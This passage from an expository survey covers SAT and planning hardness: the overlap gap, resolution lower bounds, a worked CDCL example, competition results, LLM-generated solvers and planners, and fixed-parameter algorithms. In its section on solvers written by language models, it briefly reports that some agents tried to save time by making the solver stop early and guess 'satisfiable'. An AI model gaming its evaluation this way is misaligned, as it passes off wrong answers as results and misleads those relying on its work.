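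For random k-SAT, pairs of solutions show a gap only above about half the satisfiability threshold, so Bresler and Huang looked for forbidden arrangements of many solutions at once. They proved that for large k, low-degree polynomial algorithms fail at clause densities above about 4.91 × 2^k ln k / k. These algorithms compute each variable's value as a polynomial of limited degree in the input, and they can simulate the main phase of Fix, local algorithms and a limited number of rounds of survey propagation. The result holds even if the algorithm is allowed to leave a small fraction of clauses unsatisfied.

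The argument needs the algorithm to succeed along the entire chain, so for low-degree polynomials it rules out only those that almost never fail. An agent might accept one that works half the time. For local algorithms, which set each variable by looking only at nearby clauses, Bresler and Huang proved the stronger result that the probability of success shrinks almost as fast as exp(−n^(1/3)).

Gamarnik's survey *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) mentions evidence that low-degree polynomials may be the most powerful polynomial-time algorithms for random problems of this kind. There are known exceptions, such as k-XOR, in which each clause specifies whether the number of true literals must be odd or even. Its solutions have an overlap gap, but Gaussian elimination finds a solution quickly because the clauses are linear equations. Many researchers treated this as an algebraic oddity until Li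 and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, found an overlap gap in the shortest-path problem on random networks. Two nearly shortest routes that share half their length would create a short loop near one of the endpoints, and such networks have few short loops. So nearly shortest routes coincide or barely overlap, and no stable algorithm can reliably find one. Standard route-finding algorithms succeed because they are unstable, meaning that closing one road can change the whole route.

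Koehler and Shin (2025), in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem*, showed that local search fails when searching for a single route but succeeds when searching for the tree of shortest routes from one point to all the others. Unlike k-SAT, the shortest path problem has relatively few near-optimal solutions, so it is an imperfect guide to what might work on k-SAT. The overlap gap is good evidence that stable methods fail, but much weaker evidence that all methods do. According to *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026), it was still open in October 2026 whether some polynomial-time algorithm finds solutions well beyond the clustering threshold.

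### Proving that there is no solution

Below the threshold, a solver only has to find a solution, but above it the solver has to prove that none exists, which takes the usual methods exponential time on typical formulas as well as the worst ones.

Most of these methods amount to resolution. Resolution derives (A or B) from the clauses (x or A) and (not x or B), and it refutes a formula by deriving a clause with no literals. When a backtracking solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, one can extract a resolution proof from its run. The same is true of a CDCL solver, which learns a new clause from each contradiction it finds. Both kinds of solver therefore need at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof of unsatisfiability.

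Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for 3-SAT at any fixed ratio of 5.6 or more, almost every random formula is unsatisfiable, but every resolution proof of this has at least (1 + ε)ⁿ clauses, for some ε > 0 that depends on the ratio. The proofs are long because any small set of clauses from a random formula contains many variables that occur only once in the set, so the set is always satisfiable. Any contradiction must therefore involve a fixed fraction of all the clauses, and a proof that combines so many must contain very long clauses. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson later showed that if every resolution proof for a formula needs such long clauses, every proof also needs exponentially many clauses.

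The formulas beyond the peak, the second "easy" in the experiments, looked easy because they were small. In a rough calculation, when a backtracking solver has set a fraction δ of the variables, about 1.5αδ(1 − δ) three-literal clauses per remaining variable have only two literals left. Once this number exceeds 1, the threshold for 2-SAT, these short clauses usually contradict one another and the solver can abandon the branch. At a ratio of 10, this happens after about 7% of the variables are set. With 50 variables that means setting four and exploring 16 branches, but with 1,000 variables it means setting 72 and exploring about 5 × 10²¹. Choosing the variables cleverly reduces the number of branches, but by Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem it still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

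The theorem applies only to solvers based on resolution. The subexponential counting algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis can also prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, since a count of zero means it has no solution. On random unsatisfiable formulas, they eventually become faster than resolution-based solvers, but only at impractical sizes. They do not contradict Uriel Feige's hypothesis, described in *Super Strong ETH is False for Random k-SAT*, that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random k-SAT formulas at large constant ratios.

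### What random formulas leave out

Random 3-SAT is a convenient test for solvers, and more recently for language models, because anyone can generate new formulas and adjust their difficulty with one number. This is possible only because the formulas have little structure. Their clauses are all the same length and independent of one another, and no variable has a special role. By contrast, a formula that describes a circuit or a timetable has repeated parts, and some of its variables matter far more than others.

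The ratio of clauses to variables may indicate almost nothing about whether such a formula is satisfiable or how hard it is to solve. If a satisfiable formula has a million variables, adding the eight clauses on x, y and z with every combination of signs makes it unsatisfiable but raises the ratio by only 0.000008. A solver that starts with these three variables can prove unsatisfiability in a few steps. Random formulas at low ratios almost never contain such a group of clauses. Adding clauses on new variables that occur nowhere else can lower the ratio of a hard formula to almost any value without making it easier. CDCL solvers can solve some industrial formulas with millions of variables and still fail on random unsatisfiable ones with several hundred.

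## How SAT solvers handle formulas from industry

Industrial formulas encode engineering questions. To check a redesigned circuit, for example, an engineer can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the old and new circuits give different outputs. A satisfying assignment gives an input that exposes a mistake, and a proof of unsatisfiability shows that the two circuits always agree. Engineers ask similar questions about software, and package managers use SAT to determine which programs can be installed together. Most solvers for these formulas use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which researchers developed in the late 1990s from the Davis–Putnam procedure.

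### One conflict, step by step

Suppose that a user wants to install some packages. Each variable is true if the user installs the package with the same letter, and there are six clauses:

1. (not a or b): A needs B.
2. (not c or d): C needs D.
3. (not e or f): E needs F.
4. (not b or not f or g): B and F together need G.
5. (not f or not g): F and G are incompatible.
6. (c or e): the user wants C or E.

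The solver begins with a decision, which is a guess about one variable, say that a is true. Only one literal in clause 1 can now satisfy it, so b must be true. This deduction is called unit propagation. Nothing else follows, so the solver makes a second decision, that c is true, and clause 2 forces d to be true. The third decision, that e is true, forces f to be true through clause 3 and then g through clause 4. But under clause 5, f and g cannot both be true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

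Plain backtracking would now set e to false and might later set f to true, which leads to the same conflict again. A CDCL solver first works out what caused the conflict. It takes clause 5, which the assignment violates, and resolves it with clause 4, which had forced g to be true. The two literals on g cancel, leaving (not b or not f), which means that B and F cannot go together. The solver stops resolving here because only one of the remaining literals, "not f", depends on the latest decision. It then adds this learned clause to the formula. This removes no solutions, because the clause follows from the original ones.

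The solver then returns to the earliest point at which the learned clause would have forced a variable's value, just after the first decision, when b was already true. The decision about c had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver undoes it too, a step known as backjumping. Now the learned clause forces f to be false, clause 3 forces e to be false, clause 6 forces c to be true and clause 2 forces d to be true. Every clause is satisfied, and g can take either value. In an industrial formula there may be thousands of unrelated decisions between a and e, and the learned clause prevents the solver from reaching the same conflict under other combinations of them.

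The order of decisions greatly affects running time. Many solvers keep a score for each variable, raise it when the variable is involved in a conflict and let it decay over time, so that the search concentrates on variables from recent conflicts. In the example, b, f and g would gain points and d would not. Solvers also restart frequently, discarding all the decisions but keeping the learned clauses and the scores, so the next attempt begins with the variables that now score highest.

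Learned clauses eventually fill memory and slow propagation, so solvers regularly delete the ones that seem least useful. Solvers are often compared by PAR-2 score, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) reports that a new deletion rule lowered the PAR-2 score of Kissat, a leading solver, by about 40% on complex arithmetic circuits, but by only 4.7% on the formulas of the 2022 SAT Competition.

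### Competition results

The SAT Competition runs solvers on the same formulas under the same limits. A solver that reports a formula satisfiable must output a satisfying assignment, and a sequential solver that reports one unsatisfiable must output a proof that a separate program can check.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of that year's main track solved 327 of 400 formulas, or 82%, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. Such solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses. A few of the 2025 formulas were so large that some solvers ran out of memory just reading them. The 2026 numbers come from the competition's rules and from *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a report by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob.

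| Year and track | Time per formula | Best solver | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, main | 5,000 s | AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 |
| 2025, parallel | 1,000 s | MallobSat | 337 |
| 2026, main | 5,000 s | satsuma-iter+kissat | 276 |
| 2026, parallel (32 cores) | 1,000 s | mallob-quick | 300 |
| 2026, cloud (800 cores) | 200 s | mallob-quick | 301 |

The drop from 327 to 276 does not mean that solvers got worse, because the formulas change every year. Their number is not fixed in advance either, and SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gave only a planned range of 300 to 600 formulas for 2026. The organisers also look for challenging formulas, including some from mathematics and puzzles. In 2025 they chose 400 formulas, 62 of which had answers they did not know at the time. The 82% solved therefore probably understates how often solvers succeed in everyday industrial use.

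In the 2026 results, extra hardware also helped little with the formulas that remain. The cloud solver had 160,000 core-seconds per formula, five times as many as the parallel solver, and solved one more formula. But it had to finish in a fifth of the time, so most of the additional computing power went into finishing faster.

### Solvers that language models write

AI agents now improve solvers too. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents repeatedly rewrite an entire solver. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, one agent planned changes and another made them. If the new version passed correctness tests, SATLUTION ran it on all 400 of the 2024 formulas and used the results to guide the next round.

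On the 2025 formulas, which were not used in this process, the three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344. The official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 on the same machines, so the best version solved 13 more, or about 4%. Yu and colleagues call this a win over human-designed solvers, but the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB had also optimised it with a language model. It is also unclear which changes helped, because the agents added more than 10,000 lines of closely connected code.

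The correctness tests were necessary. In an early trial without fixed rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed and another 8 produced much slower solvers. Some agents tried to save time by having the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable.

Gains from other projects of this kind vary widely. Sun and colleagues' AutoSAT uses a language model to rewrite a solver's heuristics. It beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but it beat Kissat on only four. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) reports an 11% better PAR-2 score for Z3, a widely used program for software verification. Rewriting the formula can also help. Sakana AI used a language model to improve the translation of a programming-contest problem into SAT, which made its solver up to ten times faster.

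In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had agents write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, rather than use one solver for everything. A family is a set of formulas from the same source. The agent was given 80% of the family, and its solver was tested on the other 20%. These specialists cost $37 each on average. Green and colleagues compared each one with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on the family's training formulas. The specialists had better PAR-2 scores on 121 of the 189 families. Their scores were 12 times lower on average (geometric mean), or five times lower with proof-checking time included.

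Most specialist solvers work by recovering the original problem from the clauses. Only 16% relied on CDCL alone. In one family, the formulas encode the placement of rooks on a chessboard. The specialist detects the board and shows that the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold. However, a specialist can fail on unfamiliar formulas. On one family, the specialist scored 10,000 times worse than the conventional solver because the test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any the agent had seen.

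The gains were also smaller in real use. Green and colleagues put specialist solvers into five existing systems and tested them on new tasks. In two systems that check circuits, the specialists were 2.2 and 1.2 times as fast as the built-in methods, even with proof checking, although one specialist could handle only half of the new tasks. In a system that verifies C programs, the specialist took more than twice as long as the built-in solver, even without proof checking.

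A solver built from more than a hundred of Green and colleagues' prototypes won what they call the SAT track of the 2026 competition, apparently the ranking for satisfiable formulas. The overall winner of the main track was satsuma-iter+kissat. The competition now has separate prizes for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which cannot win the regular ones.

### Why industrial formulas are easy

A good explanation of why CDCL works so well must identify a property that industrial formulas have and that guarantees a solver finishes quickly. Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi devoted a 2020 chapter, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*, to this problem. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) conclude in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that no known property meets both conditions for industrial formulas in general.

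In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman suggested that small backdoors help explain how solvers handle large formulas from industry. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given suitable values, leaves a formula that a fast method can solve. In the package example, f is a backdoor by itself. Clause 4 is the only clause with three literals, and either value of f leaves at most two literals per clause, so a 2-SAT algorithm can solve the rest quickly. Williams and his colleagues found a backdoor of only 12 variables, which have 4,096 combinations of values, in a planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables. But there are more than 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 7,000, so a small backdoor helps only if the solver has some way of finding it.

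Later measurements weakened the case that small backdoors explain why CDCL solves industrial formulas quickly. Singh and colleagues report that these formulas often have large backdoors, and that backdoor size correlates only weakly with CDCL's running time.

Backdoors also fit an earlier observation by Gomes, Selman and others. When a backtracking solver makes some of its choices at random, it may solve a formula in a second on one run and fail to solve it in a day on another. The fast runs happen to set the important variables early. The distribution of running times can be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a run lasting longer than t falls only as a power of t. Restarting with new random choices is an effective way to avoid the long runs. If a run takes one second with probability 10% and a million seconds otherwise, the average is about 900,000 seconds, but a solver that restarts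 after every second needs only ten seconds on average.

This is good evidence that restarts help a solver recover from unlucky choices, but it does not explain why short runs exist. Restarts cannot help on a formula where every run is long, such as a large random formula well above the satisfiability threshold. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, whereas a CDCL solver keeps its learned clauses and often returns to the same part of the search.

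Another proposal concerns community structure. If we draw a dot for each variable and connect variables that share a clause, the dots in most industrial formulas form clusters with many connections inside and few between them. The usual measure is modularity, the share of connections inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. In 2014 Zack Newsham and colleagues found that modularity and the number of communities predicted the running times of CDCL solvers better than the numbers of variables and clauses did.

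High modularity cannot by itself explain why solvers do well on formulas from industry. Suppose a formula consists of 100 copies of a smaller formula that is hard to refute, each with its own variables. Its modularity is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, because the copies share no connections. To show that it is unsatisfiable, a solver still has to refute one of the copies, which is as hard as refuting the smaller formula alone.

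Chunxiao Li and colleagues, including Ganesh, therefore looked at hierarchical structure in 2021. They divided each community into smaller communities, and those into still smaller ones. Measures of this hierarchy predicted running time well and separated easy industrial formulas from hard random and artificial ones with high accuracy. The 100 copies are no longer a counterexample if each copy is one large community that does not divide further. Li and colleagues did not prove that a good hierarchy makes a formula easy, so this is also only a correlation, though a stronger one.

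The simplest way to predict how a solver will perform on a formula may be to run it on others from the same source. In Green and colleagues' data, the conventional solvers' PAR-2 scores on one part of a family had a rank correlation of 0.88 with their scores on the rest. This correlation does not show what the formulas have in common.

There are better explanations for particular kinds of formula. *SAT-based Analysis of Large Real-world Feature Models is Easy* (2015) studied formulas that describe the possible configurations of a product, including one based on the Linux kernel. Most of the variables were unrestricted, meaning that when the solver sets one, either value still allows a solution. The solver therefore rarely has to backtrack.

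Singh and colleagues' own explanation concerns unsatisfiable formulas from circuit checking. Consider two circuits that add the same two numbers in opposite orders. One can compare them column by column, starting from the right. After each column, the only fact needed for the next one is that both circuits carry the same digit. Singh and colleagues call such a division into pieces, together with a summary after each piece, a proofdoor. They proved that a formula with a proofdoor has a resolution proof of size at most a constant times

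n × 3^(w+s) × k × c.

Here n is the number of variables, k the number of pieces and c the largest number of clauses in a summary. The number w measures how tangled each piece is, and s is the number of clauses from the previous summary that each new summary clause depends on. If w and s grow no faster than log n, and k and c no faster than n, the proof has polynomial size. Singh and colleagues showed that this holds for formulas that check whether floating-point addition gives the same result in either order. These formulas have large pathwidth, a measure related to treewidth, so older guarantees for formulas of small width do not cover them.

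The result guarantees a fast run only if the CDCL solver makes the right choices, and dividing the same kind of circuit poorly can require exponentially large summaries. A complete theory may be impossible, because Singh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide for every family of formulas whether the family has polynomial-size proofs.

### What resolution cannot do

Clause learning makes solvers much stronger than plain backtracking. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) proves an exponential gap between the two, even for CDCL solvers that make their choices by fixed rules. As with random formulas, a CDCL solver still needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof. Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved that, with the right decisions and restarts, CDCL can match any resolution proof with at most a polynomial increase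 in length. But the right decisions can be hard to find, because finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard even when one exists.

The best-known formulas that are hard for resolution state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. There is a variable for each pigeon and hole, a clause for each pigeon requiring it to be in some hole, and a clause for every hole and pair of pigeons forbidding them to share it. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of its shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. Plain CDCL solvers are already slow at around 21 pigeons and 20 holes, where the formula has only 420 variables and 4,221 clauses.

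Resolution fails here because it has no efficient way to count. A stronger proof system called cutting planes works with inequalities. With three pigeons and two holes, let p, q and r be 1 if the first, second and third pigeon, respectively, is in a given hole and 0 otherwise. The clauses for that hole become p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(p + q + r) ≤ 3, so p + q + r is at most 1.5. Since it is a whole number, it is at most 1. The two holes therefore hold at most two pigeons, but the clauses that require each pigeon to be in a hole add up to at least three placements. The number of steps in this argument grows only polynomially with the number of pigeons, and the rook specialist uses essentially the same argument.

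Solvers can also exploit symmetry. Swapping two holes does not change the formula, so we may assume that the first pigeon is in the first hole. This removes one pigeon and one hole, and repeating the step soon produces a contradiction. The program satsuma applies this idea to general formulas. It adds short clauses that rule out symmetric copies of solutions, simplifies the formula and then looks for new symmetries. Satsuma improved the PAR-2 score of the solver CaDiCaL by 22% on the 2025 competition formulas, according to Markus Anders, Cayden Codel and Marijn Heule in *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*, edited by Ignatiev and Szeider (2026). In 2026, satsuma combined with Kissat won the competition's main track.

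Parity causes a similar difficulty. A Tseitin formula has a variable for each connection in a network and specifies, for each point, whether an odd or even number of its connections are true. If the number of "odd" points is odd, the formula is unsatisfiable, because adding up the true connections at every point counts each one twice, so the total must be even. On well-connected networks, resolution proofs of this are exponentially long, but Gaussian elimination can establish it in polynomial time. In the same volume, Paul Beame and Glenn Sun describe Xorcle, a version of CDCL that learns from parity equations as well as clauses. Its running time on Tseitin formulas appears to grow almost polynomially.

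These limits concern proofs of unsatisfiability, but a solver can use any method to find a satisfying assignment. *GaloisSAT* (2026) combines Kissat with a search based on algebra over finite fields. The combination solved all 179 of the 2024 competition formulas in its test, while Kissat alone solved 157, but the test included only formulas already known to be satisfiable.

Stronger reasoning can also move the work from the solver to the proof checker. On one family of formulas, Green and colleagues' specialist solver had a PAR-2 score 917 times lower than the best conventional solver's. When they included the time to check its proofs, its score was more than three times higher.

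## Why planners solve most benchmark tasks

PSPACE contains NP, so planning is at least as hard as SAT in the worst case. Planning programs, or planners, still solve most of the tasks they are tested on. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* compared several planners on 1,150 tasks from 37 domains, most of them from the International Planning Competition. A domain is a family of tasks with the same kinds of actions, such as loading and driving trucks. The planner LAMA solved 1,065 of the tasks, or 93%.

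### How short descriptions produce long plans

In classical planning, the agent always knows the current state, and every action has one possible outcome. A task consists of true-or-false facts, an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, facts it makes true and facts it makes false ("deletes").

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. He called his results "not encouraging" for programs meant to plan in any domain. His theorem does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. Some sharper lower bounds in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* assume the hypothesis, so the refutation removed their basis.

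A task with n facts has 2ⁿ states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, but it can come very close to that limit. Suppose that facts a, b and c are all false and the goal is to make them all true, with three actions:

- If a is false, make it true.
- If a is true and b is false, make b true and a false.
- If a and b are true and c is false, make c true and a and b false.

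Only one action is possible at each step, and the plan counts from 0 to 7 in binary, which takes seven actions. With 50 facts and 50 actions of this kind, the only plan has more than a quadrillion steps. A better search method would not help, because the planner would still have to write down every step. If the actions never made a fact false, one step per fact would be enough, so 50 facts would need at most 50 steps.

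### Ignoring what actions undo

Most successful planners use this simplification, known as the delete relaxation, to guide their search. They ignore everything that actions make false, solve the easier task that remains, and use the number of actions in its plan as a heuristic, which is an estimate of the distance to the goal.

Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, illustrates the idea with a small delivery task. A van and a parcel are at a depot, a second parcel is at a shop, and the two parcels must swap places. The shortest real plan has six actions: load the first parcel, drive to the shop, unload it, load the second parcel, drive back and unload that one. In the relaxed task, the van counts as being at both the depot and the shop after the first drive, so the second parcel can be unloaded at the depot without driving back, and five actions are enough.

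Along the real plan, the estimate goes 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It never rises and stays level only once, when the loaded van drives to the shop. A planner that always searches for a lower estimate therefore has to look at most two actions ahead.

Relaxed tasks are easier because facts stay true once achieved, so no action is needed more than once. A planner can find a relaxed plan in polynomial time, although Bylander proved that finding the shortest one is NP-hard. The planner FF, which Hoffmann developed with Bernhard Nebel, uses a relaxed plan that may be slightly longer than the shortest one. Planners of this type far outperformed the others at the 2000 competition, and by 2004 relaxed plans guided 12 of the 13 competing planners that did not aim for shortest plans.

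### Where the estimate misleads

A search guided by such an estimate can run into three problems. It can reach a local minimum, where every way forward first makes the estimate worse, or a plateau, where nearby states all have the same estimate. It can also enter a dead end, a state from which no plan reaches the goal, without any sign of this in the estimate.

Hoffmann examined 30 benchmark domains, including all those from the first four competitions, and proved how the estimate behaves when it is exactly the length of the shortest relaxed plan. Of these domains, 24 have no undetected dead ends. In 17 of the 24, the number of steps needed to escape a local minimum has a limit that does not grow with task size, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima. In 12 of the 17, the same kind of limit applies to plateaus. FF's search would take polynomial time in these 12 domains if it had the exact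 estimate.

The estimate FF uses is approximate, but it seems to be good enough. Hoffmann sampled states from 230 groups of random tasks, in 11 domains where the exact estimate has no local minima. In 220 of the groups, he found no state from which the approximate estimate had to rise on the way to the goal. FF also does very well in 11 of the 12 domains with both limits. In the twelfth, the proven limit is 31 steps, and searching every sequence of 31 actions is infeasible even though 31 is a constant.

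In Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks, the estimate can mislead the search. Suppose the arm holds block C, block B is on block A, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The arm has to put C down first. In the relaxed task, it can stack C on B and then pick up B, because B still counts as clear with C on top of it. The estimate is 3, and putting C down raises it to 4. With taller stacks, the search may need arbitrarily many steps before the estimate improves. In Mystery, a transport domain with limited fuel, the relaxation ignores fuel consumption, so a truck can run out of fuel while the goal still appears reachable.

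### Some plan or the shortest plan

Many of these domains are easy only if any plan will do. Helmert (2006) studied the domains of the 2002 and 2004 competitions in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*. In five of them (Depot, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite and Zenotravel), an algorithm can find a plan in polynomial time by achieving one goal after another, for example by delivering one parcel at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in all five. For Rovers and Satellite, this follows from the NP-hardness of covering a set of requirements with as few items as possible.

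In other domains, even deciding whether a plan exists is hard. This problem is NP-complete for the card game Freecell and NP-hard for Pipesworld, which models oil products in pipelines. It is PSPACE-complete for Airport, where aircraft must taxi without coming too close to one another, and some Airport tasks have only exponentially long plans. Yet FF did fairly well on the competition's Airport tasks, some of which reproduce real traffic at Munich Airport. Hoffmann notes that these tasks are far from the domain's worst cases.

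### Width

Lipovetzky and Geffner propose another explanation, based on a search procedure, IW(k), that uses no heuristic. IW(k) explores states in order of their distance from the start, but keeps a new state only if it contains some combination of at most k facts that no earlier state contained. If a task has 1,000 facts, IW(1) keeps at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and IW(2) keeps at most about half a million.

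Suppose the only goal in the delivery task is to have the first parcel at the shop. IW(1) tries loading the parcel and, separately, driving to the shop, and keeps both resulting states. It then discards the state in which the van is at the shop with the parcel inside, because neither fact is new, so it never delivers the parcel. IW(2) keeps that state because the pair of facts is new, and unloading the parcel then achieves the goal.

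The width of a task is the smallest w that allows a chain of sets of at most w facts, starting with facts that are true initially. Adding one suitable action to every shortest plan for one set must give a shortest plan for the next, and every shortest plan for the last set must also be a shortest plan for the goal. Here the chain is "parcel in van", then "parcel in van and van at shop", then "parcel at shop", so the width is 2. On a task of width w, IW(w) finds a shortest plan in time that grows roughly as n^w.

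To measure width in practice, Lipovetzky and Geffner split benchmark tasks into 37,921 tasks with one goal each and recorded the smallest k for which IW(k) succeeded. This k can be lower than the true width but never higher. Averaged over domains, k was 1 for 37.0% of tasks, 2 for 51.3% and higher for 11.7%. Averaging over domains matters because more than half of the tasks came from a single domain in which k = 1 always sufficed. The domains where many tasks needed k above 2 include Barman (mixing cocktails), Openstacks (scheduling production), Tidybot (a household robot) and the puzzle Sokoban.

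Real tasks usually have several goals, and their joint width can be large. A version of the search that achieves them one at a time still solved 819 of the 1,150 original tasks, slightly more than the 789 solved by a basic planner with a relaxation heuristic. This suggests that much of the difficulty of benchmark tasks comes from combining goals. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, by Bonet and Geffner, relates the low width of single goals to the existence of a general strategy that solves every task in a domain optimally while keeping track of only a few facts at a time.

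### Language models as planners

Early language models planned badly, and renaming the objects and actions made them worse. On Blocksworld tasks from *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 when the names were misleading and 12 of 600 when they were random. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained on planning tasks produced no valid plans after renaming, and often still used the original Blocksworld actions. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, because it never uses the meaning of a name.

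One way around this weakness is to have the model write a heuristic and leave the search to a planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models for 25 Python heuristics per domain, tested them on small tasks and kept the best. A bad heuristic can slow the search down but cannot make it return an invalid plan. With DeepSeek R1's heuristics, the planner solved 373 of 720 new tasks, compared with 243 with FF's heuristic. The best standard heuristic solved 324, even though it ran in a much faster planner written in C++. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

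One of the largest gains was in Spanner, a domain in which an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. The delete relaxation ignores this, so a single spanner seems enough for every nut, and the agent may walk past the others. DeepSeek's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there are too few. It solved 70 of 90 tasks, while each standard heuristic solved 30.

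Newer models can also write whole plans themselves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports tests on 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 competition, are classical planners.

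| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, despite the random names, but never the other four. After renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, so familiarity with the domains cannot explain most of its success.

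Different domains were difficult for the models and the classical planners. Gemini solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Miconic, where an elevator carries passengers and the relaxation heuristic has no local minima, Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 tasks and Gemini solved 36. The models used far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds. The test accepted any valid plan, and classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest plans.

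### Were the benchmarks chosen because they are easy?

Planners may do well on benchmarks because of which tasks were chosen, and the same concern applies to the problems people pose in general. Helmert (2006), in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, cautiously refers to the "perceived efficiency" of planners. He found that about half of the standard benchmarks are closely related to transport planning, and that simple polynomial-time algorithms can solve most of those. Researchers often design new methods to fix weaknesses on particular benchmarks. Competitions have mostly used tasks that have a plan, so planners have rarely had to prove that none exists.

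Random tasks avoid this kind of selection, but most of them are easy too. In 1996 Bylander analysed tasks with randomly generated actions. When there are few actions, a simple test usually shows that no plan exists, and when there are many, a simple hill-climbing search usually finds one. In 2004 Jussi Rintanen studied the region in between, where tasks change from mostly unsolvable to mostly solvable. A planner that translates tasks into SAT outperformed two heuristic-search planners there, even though heuristic search had dominated the competitions. Good results on benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about tasks with a different structure.

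The explanations are more useful than the success rates because readers can check whether they apply to a new domain. Sokoban lacks several of the helpful properties. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Achieving one goal can block the others, and the version of IW that pursues goals one at a time solved only 3 of 30 Sokoban tasks. LAMA solved 28 of the same 30, although Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. The 2023 competition's Sokoban tasks included mazes of 99 by 99 squares with up to 79 boxes, and the best heuristic in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison solved 43 of 90.

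## Small structural parameters and fixed-parameter algorithms

A parameter is a number k that measures some feature of an instance other than its size, such as the width of a planning task. On a task with n facts, the search IW(k) takes about n^k steps, which is polynomial for each fixed k but soon becomes impractical as k grows. With 1,000 facts, going from width 2 to width 4 multiplies the number of steps by a million.

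For some problems the running time depends on the parameter in a much less damaging way. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in at most

f(k) × n^c

steps, where f is a computable function and the constant c does not depend on k. The function f may grow exponentially or faster, but k no longer appears in the exponent of n.

### Ten cancellations among a thousand appointments

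Vertex Cover is the problem of deciding whether some k points of a network touch all its connections. Suppose the points are 1,000 appointments and a connection joins any two that clash. With k = 10, the problem is to decide whether cancelling ten appointments can remove every clash. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten, and checking a billion per second would take eight million years.

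A search tree is much faster. The agent picks any clash and tries cancelling each of its two appointments, because at least one must be cancelled. It then does the same with the next remaining clash. Every cancellation uses up one of the ten allowed, so the tree has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Doubling the number of appointments multiplies the number of subsets by about a thousand, but the limit on leaves stays the same. An agent that does not know the smallest sufficient k can try 0, 1, 2 and so on, since the limits for all the earlier trees add up to less than the limit for the last one.

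A rule due to Samuel Buss shrinks the instance before the search starts. If k is 10, an appointment that clashes with eleven others must be cancelled, because keeping it would mean cancelling all eleven. The agent cancels it, lowers k to 9 and looks for appointments with more than nine clashes. When the rule no longer applies, each appointment has at most k clashes, so k cancellations can remove at most k² clashes. If more than k² remain, k cancellations are not enough. Otherwise the agent has at most 100 clashes left, even if the diary began with a million appointments.

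The small instance that remains is called a kernel. Every FPT problem has one, though it may be exponentially large in k. Suppose an algorithm solves the problem in time f(k) × n^c. If n is greater than f(k), this is less than n^(c+1), so the algorithm solves the instance in polynomial time. If n is at most f(k), the instance is already a kernel.

### Treewidth

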